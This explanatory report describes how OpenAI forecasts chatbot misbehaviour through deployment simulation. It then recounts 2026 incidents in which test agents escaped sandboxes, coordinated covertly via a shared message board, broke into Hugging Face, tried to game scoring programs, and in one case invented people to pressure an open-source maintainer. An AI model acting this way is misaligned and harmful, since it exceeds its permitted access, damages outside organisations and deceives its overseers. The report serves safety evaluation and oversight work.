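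## GPT-5.4: forecasting behaviour in use before release

OpenAI learned how flattering its April 2025 update was when users complained after the launch. Developers would rather know before a launch how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary conversations. OpenAI estimates this with deployment simulation, which runs the new model on past conversations and counts the faults in its replies. Williams and colleagues tested the method on GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. They forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and then measured those rates in real use. The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly, but one forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

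### How the simulation works

Suppose the company behind the bank's assistant wants to replace the underlying model. Last month a clerk asked the old assistant to draft a letter about a late fee, then asked for a shorter version, then asked whether the fee was correct. The company deletes the old assistant's final answer, gives the new model everything before it, and has it write a new answer. If the company does this with 100,000 conversations and the new model invents a fee in 30 of them, the forecast rate of invented fees after release is 30 per 100,000 conversations.

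OpenAI's procedure has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws a random sample of users' messages from recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed. It keeps each conversation up to the sampled message, a stretch called the prefix, and discards the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply to each prefix.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that aren't yet on OpenAI's list.
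4. The team adds any important new kinds to the list and fixes the instructions for a grader, an AI model that labels each reply. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast, which the team then freezes.
5. After release, the team runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the results with the forecast.

The failure-rate formula takes the share of each situation from the old conversations and the failure rates from the new model. Nobody has to list the situations, because a random sample of those conversations already contains them in roughly the right proportions.

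The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, so the user never reacts to what the new model wrote, and the earlier replies are still the old model's. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates, although it might matter more for faults that build up over a long conversation.

### The design of the study

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Roughly 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, in each case the "Thinking" version, which reasons before it answers. All the users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. The team left out business accounts, employees, temporary chats, programming tasks and any conversation with an attached file, so the results are weak evidence of how the models behave in those settings, such as when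 someone uploads a spreadsheet at work.

Eleven of the 20 categories concern harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouraging a user's emotional dependence. Most of the other nine concern honesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies both before and after release. Using one grader makes the comparison fair, but a forecast can match the later count and still be wrong about how often the behaviour occurs. If the grader misses half of all invented facts in both sets, a forecast of half the true rate could look perfect. For the same reason, a simulation of the April 2025 update would have helped only if a grader or the audit had looked for flattery.

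The team compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumed that each rate would match the previous model's. The other used OpenAI's difficult prompts, taken from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. To turn a score on those prompts into a rate, the team fitted a line for each category to the logarithms of the scores and real rates of three earlier models. Three points are few for fitting a line, and the team could make this comparison only for nine categories of harmful content.

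Before release, the team registered three hypotheses in a public archive: the simulation would forecast more accurately than the previous model's rates, it would forecast more accurately than the difficult prompts, and no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 3 in 100,000 replies. It registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026. After release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered revised forecasts on 20 April. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the results from real use until the next day.

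The revised forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcome, but OpenAI didn't have them when it decided to launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the public announcement of the method, mentions the registration but not the revision.

### Rises and falls

In 13 cases across three launches, the real rate of a kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). The team analysed two of the three launches in retrospect.

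The gap of five cases comes from only two categories, extremism (three cases) and violent wrongdoing (two). None of the models produced extremist content on the difficult prompts, so the prompts couldn't show a change, and the team counted each tie as a miss. This is a weakness of fixed prompts, which stop being informative once every model passes. Excluding the ties, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. With small changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

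The simulation was right about large changes 84% of the time across all 20 categories, including the ones with no comparable prompts. However, this figure covers only categories whose rates turned out to change a lot. Before a launch, a developer doesn't know which categories those will be and has to decide whether to believe the predicted changes. The published forecasts for GPT-5.4 included eight changes from GPT-5.2's real rates by a factor of at least 1.5. Five went in the predicted direction. For the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and "calculator hacking"), the simulation predicted an improvement, but the behaviour became more common.

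### Forecasts of the rates

In its announcement, OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate is 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is limited evidence of forecasting accuracy because some kinds of misbehaviour are over a hundred times as common as others, and the previous model's rates would also reflect these differences.

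The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
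| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The method's clearest success was its forecast for lying about tools, where the rate more than tripled and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. In calculator hacking, the model uses its browser tool to do sums while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast for this behaviour was 21 times too low, so anyone relying on it would have expected the behaviour to almost disappear. For harmful content, the forecast was too low in eight of the eleven categories, and in a safety test underestimating is more dangerous than overestimating.

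The simulation beat the assumption of no change in 11 of the 20 categories, little better than a coin toss. On average it did slightly worse, so the results didn't support the main hypothesis. The team scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real count:

score = −[k ln p + (n − k) ln(1 − p)] / n

where p is the forecast rate and k is the number of replies flagged out of n. A lower score is better. Errors on common behaviours count for more under this rule. The simulation lost more ground on fabricated facts, where its forecast was 2.5 times too low, than on calculator hacking.

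The simulation had the worse average only because of the fabricated facts category. The team had also registered GPT-5.2's rate for that category as 74 instead of 267.7 because of a transcription error, and correcting it turned a slight advantage for the simulation into a slight disadvantage. Neither difference was statistically significant. Each p-value in the table is the probability of an average result at least this favourable to the simulation if neither method were really better.

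| Version of the analysis | Against "same as last model" | Against difficult prompts |
|---|---|---|
| First forecasts, March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Revised forecasts, April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After correcting errors | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The result against the difficult prompts looks better, with the simulation ahead in six of nine categories. But after seeing the outcomes, the team found a mistake in its handling of the prompts, and correcting it made the prompts a stronger baseline. Williams and colleagues say that the final result shouldn't count as confirmation, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The first forecasts, the only ones available before the launch, didn't meet that threshold.

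The simulation beat the "same as last model" forecast in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. The team thinks this is because the simulation's error is fairly constant. When a rate hardly changes, repeating the old figure gives almost no error, so the simulation has little room to do better.

### Where the errors came from

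A forecast can fail because people start having different conversations with the new model, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the real model works. The team separated these causes by running an extra simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own real conversations. That gives three rates to compare:

- A is the original forecast, with GPT-5.4 replying to GPT-5.2's conversations.
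- B is the extra simulation, with GPT-5.4 replying to its own conversations.
- C is GPT-5.4's real rate.

A and B differ only in the conversations, so the ratio A/B measures the effect of the change in what people asked and what the earlier replies contained. B and C differ in the test environment, so B/C measures how faithful the simulation was. The whole error is the product of the two:

A/C = (A/B) × (B/C)

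The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. For calculator hacking, the environment therefore accounted for a factor of at least 8 (21 divided by 2.5). The team suspects the main reason was that it ran the model on different software from that used to serve ChatGPT, and says it has since fixed this. That is encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

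A small total error can also result from two large errors that cancel out. If the changed conversations double the forecast and the environment halves it, the forecast will be exactly right, and fixing only the environment would make it less accurate.

Rates also vary while the same model is in use. This variation was typically larger than the typical change between successive models, though the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues therefore think it may have been better to sample only the latest conversations instead of several weeks' worth. OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, so changes in what users wanted may explain only part of the variation.

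### Searching for new kinds of misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, before OpenAI had a category for it. The team later ran its automated audit on a simulation of that launch and found that it would have discovered the behaviour in advance. The audit only needs to find some examples, so it can succeed even when the forecast rate is badly wrong. But this test covered only one fairly common behaviour, which the team already knew about when it ran the audit.

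The audit of real conversations found nothing new for GPT-5.4. The team had assumed that the audit would notice any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a true rate of 2.86 per 100,000 would occur about 20 times in 700,000 replies, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5%, so the team set its threshold at about 3 in 100,000.

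Nobody has shown that the audit notices everything that occurs ten times. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports a related test that gives some reason for doubt. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents rates misbehaviour from 0 to 4. When staff removed a category's description from the monitor's instructions, the monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases 2 or higher, but fewer than half got the 3 they deserved. Human reviewers mostly read cases rated 3 or 4, so they could easily miss a serious new behaviour. This evidence is indirect because the monitor and the ChatGPT audit are different systems.

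### Whether the model can tell it is being tested

OpenAI says evaluation awareness has affected alignment tests of its o3 and Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5. Real conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, and Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A detector labels the conversation a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
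| The model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it ("metagaming") | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| The model writes in its reasoning that this is an alignment test | 1.20–26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |

The traditional tests included attempts to provoke scheming and cheating, a public mathematics exam, and public and private coding benchmarks. The detector, a separate copy of GPT-5.2, read each whole conversation and judged whether it was a test. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or users trying out the model.

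OpenAI reports that the detector's figure for simulated conversations was 5.1%, almost the same as for real ones. The other two rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real conversations. That is a large improvement on the traditional tests, where the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test at least 67 times as often as in real use.

The detector shows what a model can work out when asked directly, even if the thought never occurred to it during the task. The other two measures rely on the model's written reasoning, so they miss any suspicion it doesn't write down. A later model might also notice that the earlier replies in a simulated conversation aren't its own.

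Other testers are trying to make written tests more realistic. Igor Ivanov, a researcher outside OpenAI, says models can't distinguish his set of scheming tests, LURE, from real use. If he is right, testers could study rare situations that might lead a model to scheme, without having to find them in past conversations.

A model can still recognise a test that replays real tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of employees' coding tasks in which Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. Astra may also mention tests more often in real use, but only its own real traffic could show whether it does. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had expressed suspicion of a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious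 flags than Sol, so expressed suspicion doesn't explain its better result.

Simulation still seems to have given Astra fewer clues that it was being tested than artificial scenarios did. In Apollo Research's tests for deception and sabotage, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at high reasoning effort and 50.6% at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment.

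### Simulating tools

An AI agent that works on a company's software reads files, runs commands and contacts servers. A simulation that replays such a task has to supply the result of each action, of which there may be hundreds. Giving an unreleased model access to the live systems would remove the need to simulate these results, but the model could leak or delete real data.

OpenAI instead had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. It tried this on about 120,000 tasks that employees had given to GPT-5.4 in Codex, and GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each. The simulating model had the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. It could run commands in the copied code and report the actual output. The original conversation let it reproduce faults such as a brief server outage, which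 matters because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave.

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 a real and a simulated version of the same turn and asked it to pick the real one. Without the aids, it picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time. With all four aids, it did so 49.5% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. As a further check, the team had GPT-5.4 redo its own real tasks, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the original records.

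The 49.5% probably overstates the simulation's realism somewhat, because the team had spent eight rounds tuning the instructions of both the simulator and the judge. In later system cards, with GPT-5.6 Sol as judge, the judge picked the simulated version 42% of the time for Sol's own launch and 42.6% for Astra's. The judge and the tested models had both changed, so the simulation had not necessarily become less realistic. A simulator can also be realistic on average but not at the moments that matter. It could imitate ordinary file listings perfectly and still react implausibly when an agent tries a stolen password.

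### A version for outsiders

OpenAI's logs are private, so outside auditors can't repeat the main study, and no independent replication appears to exist yet. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users had talked to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for free and agreed to let researchers publish the transcripts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply for 100,000 of these conversations.

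The WildChat forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent logs. When used to predict which of two models would misbehave less in a category, the WildChat forecasts were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but an auditor who relied on them for this comparison would be wrong more than a third of the time.

The graders use a model's full reasoning to detect dishonesty, but outsiders usually can't read that either. Without it, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. The effect probably varies by behaviour. A grader can recognise a false claim to have visited Paris from the reply alone, but it may need the reasoning to distinguish a lie from an honest mistake.

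WildChat may also suit OpenAI's models unusually well, since it consists of conversations with ChatGPT. Nobody knows whether forecasts based on it would be as accurate for another company's model, and it is a poor substitute for records of agents using tools. Its main advantage is that an auditor could test several companies' models on the same conversations. For a more accurate forecast, the developer could run the auditor's graders on its private logs and return only the totals, but the auditor would then have to trust the developer to choose the sample fairly.

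### Use in later launches

OpenAI had piloted the method before it published the study. The *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimated that 99.9534% of the model's replies wouldn't break OpenAI's rules on harassment, which leaves 46.6 per 100,000 that would. The revised forecast in April was 36.5 per 100,000, and the rate measured later was 63.4. If the grading stayed the same, the change that made the simulation more realistic made this forecast less accurate. OpenAI used the pilot mainly to check for a large deterioration, and the evidence supports that use better than it supports predicting exact rates.

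In April 2026, OpenAI still called the process experimental for GPT-5.5 and warned of biases that were sometimes significant. For example, it suspected that removing personal details from conversations made the grader falsely report that the model had fabricated facts, and that this affected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 differently.

By July, the forecasts were a regular part of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI now compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both would cancel out. This method gives mixed results on the GPT-5.4 data. Simulated harassment fell by 3% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Reducing GPT-5.2's real rate by 3% gives about 54 per 100,000, much closer to GPT-5.4's actual rate of 63.4 than the original forecast of 36.5. For non-violent wrongdoing, however, the same calculation gives 8.0, which is further from the actual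 rate of 11.4 than the original forecast of 12.0.

OpenAI forecast that with GPT-5.6 Sol, sexual content that breaks the rules would rise by 40%, from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and bad responses about mental health would fall by about 40%. It judged that the rise didn't materially change the model's risk. OpenAI had tested each category at a 10% significance level without correcting for the number of tests, so with 20 categories it would expect about two false alarms even if nothing had changed. The simulation contained no calculator hacking, but because the earlier forecast was off by a factor of 21, this result is reassuring only to the extent that the repairs to the software worked.

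OpenAI didn't complete the final step of its method for GPT-5.5, which was to compare its forecasts with the model's real rates. The simulation had changed so much since April that a fair comparison was no longer feasible, and OpenAI promised to prioritise such checks in future. The problem will recur as long as OpenAI keeps improving the simulation, but it could be avoided by keeping a working copy of each old version until that version's forecasts have been checked.

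OpenAI roughly checked one forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol before the public launch. Its simulation of internal coding tasks predicted that serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common than with GPT-5.5, and monitoring of employees' real use found an increase of similar size. For Astra, the simulation predicted fewer minor and serious faults than for Sol, with 13.62% of tasks flagged compared with 19.46%. OpenAI warns that employees' tasks differ from the public's, so neither result predicts how often customers will encounter these faults.

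### Rare harms and new uses

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In a service that handled a billion messages a day, a fault just below that limit could occur almost 5,000 times a day. OpenAI is working on ways to find the conversations most worth testing. One of these, LASER, described on OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog*, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models. This could help find rare faults that old conversations can provoke, but not faults that appear only in response to requests nobody has made yet.

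New requests are most likely when a model can do something its predecessor couldn't. People don't ask a chatbot to manage their email until it has access to their email, so earlier conversations contain few such requests, and reweighting can't supply the missing ones. Attackers also change their behaviour, inventing tricks for the new model that past conversations don't contain. The four launches in the study were all updates to one family of chatbots, and Williams and colleagues caution against assuming that the forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what a model can do.

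The method also depends on models revealing their intentions in their reasoning, because the graders often need this to recognise deception. If a model's reasoning reveals as little as Astra's, a fall in the measured rate of deception could mean that the model deceives people less or only that it leaves less evidence. Repeating the measurement after release would not distinguish the two.

A developer launching a new kind of product can get its first usage records from its own staff. For GPT-5.6 Sol's coding simulation, OpenAI drew partly on tasks that employees had given to an unfinished version of the model. These records include requests that people make only once they have access to the model's new abilities, but to collect them OpenAI had to let the model do real work before the simulation was complete.

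## The incidents of 2026: capability tests that reached real systems

Developers test a model's capabilities before release partly so that a dangerous model can't hurt anyone while they study it. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each reported that models in their hacking tests had acted against real people or organisations. The testers had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, so those affected were exposed to more dangerous versions than customers would be.

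### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident happened while the company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to turn a given software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran the tasks in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the internet and out of the company's other systems.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May, when agents working on separate training tasks started leaving each other notes in a shared service that supplied them with software. Some also used the service to get online. An OpenAI team noticed examples of both at the time. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run, but the responders on duty advised that the run didn't need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the flaw it had found and resumed its cyber tests on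 7 July.

By the next day agents were online again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, ran their own code in its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing which model was responsible. It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to its model only on 20 July, after an alert about its own systems.

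Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It also says its current monitoring of models' reasoning during tests would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods for detecting this behaviour after it knew what had happened.

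Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and didn't intend to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol without its cyber filters.

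Impossible tasks were a large part of the cause. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI's report describes the agents as searching Hugging Face for solutions, whereas METR's concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked. In a sample of 100 agents, METR judged that the main target was the scoring program for about 60 and solutions or other agents' records for about 30. These proportions are rough, because METR used AI agents to sort the records and didn't have time to check the results carefully. The sorting agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack.

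ExploitGym could also have failed as a measurement. The agents had found a way to produce answers that the scorer would accept without completing the tasks. They kept looking for another way to cheat because they wrongly believed that the scorer also checked their methods. If they had submitted the answers, OpenAI could have recorded perfect scores on tasks the agents had not solved.

The runs were also not independent, although most statistical methods for tests assume that they are. More than 90% of the 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack soon joined in. One agent's discovery could therefore change the behaviour of hundreds of others, which a test of a single agent would not reveal.

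### Two other ways onto the internet

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, a Claude model had broken into real systems, which belonged to three organisations. In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of data. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment.

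The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs, which together exposed several hundred rows of a company's production data. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, but then concluded that it was in a simulation. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in.

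The models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with newer models responding better, but adds that three incidents outside a controlled experiment can't establish this.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. After further study, it wrote that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. The earliest incident happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar complained that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic found them itself, but only after OpenAI's announcement prompted it to look.

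AISI had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI considered this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions.

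By these figures, Mythos 5 acted outside its task in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). However, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, so the runs influenced each other. AISI's prompts also wrongly led some agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This can't fully explain the misbehavior, because it also occurred in some runs where agents had the instructions they needed.

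| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents got online | They broke through the isolation | Testers left access open through a misunderstanding | AISI allowed it |
| How the tester found out | An alert, then contact with Hugging Face, a week after the attack ended | A review of old records, up to three months later | An alert about unusual traffic, within about three days |
| Main changes | More layers of isolation, monitoring of models' reasoning, faster shutdown | Real-time monitoring, stronger sandboxes, rules for outside testers | Tighter internet access that staff must justify, live monitoring, checks that tasks are solvable |

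Both companies also interrupted training. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused work on unreleased models for several weeks and OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026) reports that Anthropic's changes include stricter controls on training. The company also moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

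Most of this evidence comes from the organisations that ran the tests. METR's investigation is the main exception, but OpenAI set the investigation's dates and could remove non-public information, and the investigation didn't cover OpenAI's response. METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, the removals didn't affect its conclusions. Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it also plans a METR review.

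### Realism against containment

AISI gave its agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. A sealed network may lack the forgotten accounts, weak passwords and helpful strangers that an attacker could exploit, so a model's success rate there may be a poor guide to its success on the internet. But on the internet those accounts and people are real, so a model can harm someone during a test. AISI had judged this risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

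The number of runs also affects how likely a test is to include a break-in. Anthropic's six break-ins in 141,006 runs work out to about one in 23,500. At that rate, a set of 10,000 runs would have about a 35% chance of including at least one, although the true rate must vary a lot between tasks, since four of the six came from the same scenario. Capability tests now run on the scale of a small deployment. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents, so even very rare behaviour was likely to occur.

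Several barriers can make an escape much less likely if they fail independently. Two independent barriers that each fail once in 100 runs will both fail in the same run only once in 10,000, but if one weakness defeats both, the rate is still one in 100. OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could reach a shared service that was connected to the internet, and a flaw in that service let them get around the restriction. OpenAI now puts separate network controls on the sandbox and on the computers around it.

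Keeping safeguards on is another form of containment, but it changes what the test measures. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses for customers could reduce agents' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Its automatic reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it checked. These results are encouraging for customers, but a hundredfold reduction for each agent doesn't necessarily make a collective attack a hundred times less likely, because one agent can recruit others.

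### Could the testers have learned this safely?

OpenAI could have learned much of what mattered without the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had been coordinating inside its own network since May, and anyone who pieced together the records could have seen it. Running many agents in a sealed copy of the same environment, including the shared service, could have revealed how quickly they would join a common project.

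The real attack also proved that the agents could get through a working company's defences. OpenAI might have tested this on an isolated copy of Hugging Face's systems, with the company's consent, though a copy would probably have left out some of the credentials scattered around the internet. The attack revealed how slowly OpenAI's staff connected the warnings, which a rehearsal with planted alerts could have tested without risk to outsiders.

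Anthropic's incidents showed how a model reacts when its target turns out to be real, which an ordinary sealed test can't show. Testers could imitate this by building a convincing copy of a real company in an isolated network and watching whether the model stops. But a model might attack because it has correctly recognised that the company is a copy. Mythos 5 dismissed even genuine evidence that its target was real, and took the year on the systems' clocks, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.

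Anthropic now uses a simpler test before release, giving models a misconfigured hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. This can show whether a model will break the rules when it can't otherwise succeed, and it doesn't require a real target. The test would be less useful for identifying models that break the rules even when a permitted solution exists, as some agents did in AISI's runs.

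AISI's tests showed that an agent might try to manipulate a stranger. Testers could have hired maintainers to play the stranger on a private copy of a code-sharing site. The maintainers might have been more suspicious than usual, but mixing the agent's contributions with ordinary ones could have reduced this. AISI's pre-release study of GPT-6 Astra recorded supply-chain attacks entirely in simulation, so no outsider had to receive the malicious code.

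Reproducing a known danger safely is easier than discovering a new one. A simulation contains only the routes and characters its builders thought of, and simulated tools have the same limitation. AISI hadn't expected internet access for downloading tools to lead to deception of real people. The best argument for a live test is therefore that it might reveal behaviour nobody expected, but testers can't plan containment for such behaviour. If they still need live access, it makes sense to begin with a few runs, a short list of permitted sites and someone watching who can stop the runs.

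### Internal use as a test stage

METR had argued in January 2025 that a model can be dangerous before its public release. Thieves could steal it, employees could misuse it, or it could act against its developer's wishes while still inside the company. In those cases, tests scheduled just before release come too late. The Hugging Face incident strongly supports this argument, because OpenAI didn't intend to release the model mainly responsible, so a rule that required safety tests only before release would never have applied to it.

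Developers also sometimes have models stronger than any they sell. In August 2026 Anthropic revealed that it had developed a model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). AISI concluded from its own incident that harm can come from agents in internal research as well as from the misuse of public models. In October 2026 it took the view that risks now emerge during development.

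Internal use can put a developer's most sensitive systems within a model's reach. On 19 July, an experimental model related to GPT-6 Astra gained administrator control over parts of OpenAI's infrastructure. Its agents used material that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping the earlier runs had not removed the danger they had created.

A reasonable reply is that some behaviour appears only in extended use, and that a developer's own staff are the safest people to discover it. In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a model built for long tasks and later restored access. A company can pause a tool for its employees much more easily than it can withdraw a product from millions of customers.

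The ExploitGym records support the first half of this reply. OpenAI found that the longer agents were allowed to work, the more likely they became to probe the sandbox and join the message board, and some ran for days. A thousand one-hour tests will almost certainly miss a behaviour that usually begins after 20 hours, even though the tests add up to far more time.

However, a developer could begin extended use without real work, by letting the model run for days in a sealed copy of its systems. It could then give the model to a few employees for tasks they can undo, and add permissions as the records accumulate. Formal checks before training or internal use could set the conditions for each step. Somebody also has to act on the warnings. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Under that rule,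 the ExploitGym run that responders investigated on 27 June would probably have stopped that day.

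## How to schedule the tests

Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, staff know when to pause a run that may be going wrong. A developer also has to decide when to start testing, how long each stage of a release should last, and how often to check the results during each stage.

### What sets off a test

By the end of 2026, AI companies and governments had tied tests or safety reports to six kinds of event:

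| Trigger | Who has used it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in training compute | OpenAI, in its original framework | Better tools for a model that hasn't changed |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic and OpenAI, for safety reports | A jump in ability between two dates |
| A new checkpoint or training run | OpenAI | New tools, users or permissions |
| Internal use | OpenAI and Anthropic | Harm during training or testing |
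| Release | Most companies, and the US government | Anything that happens earlier |
| A material change | OpenAI, under the EU code of practice | Many small changes that add up |

Compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is the easiest trigger to plan tests around because the developer knows in advance how much it will use. The forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework* says the original version of that framework required tests for dangerous capabilities at least every time "effective" training compute doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supports testing this often, pointing out that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt, emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so something dangerous might emerge over a threefold increase or less. Testing at every doubling would put two tests inside a fivefold increase.

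Anthropic relies more on the calendar. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its current Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, provides for a Risk Report every three to six months. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that outside experts will review these reports. thezvi reads the policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time.

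The *Frontier Governance Framework* that OpenAI (2026) published in May sets a similar deadline. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU code, or if OpenAI plans to release a more capable one within a month. The last exemption is risky because plans change, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra. A company could also meet a reporting deadline by putting old test results in a new report.

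OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes a much earlier trigger. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants the argument made during training, before there is anything to deploy. The earlier timing makes sense after the Hugging Face attack, which mostly involved a model that OpenAI never meant to release.

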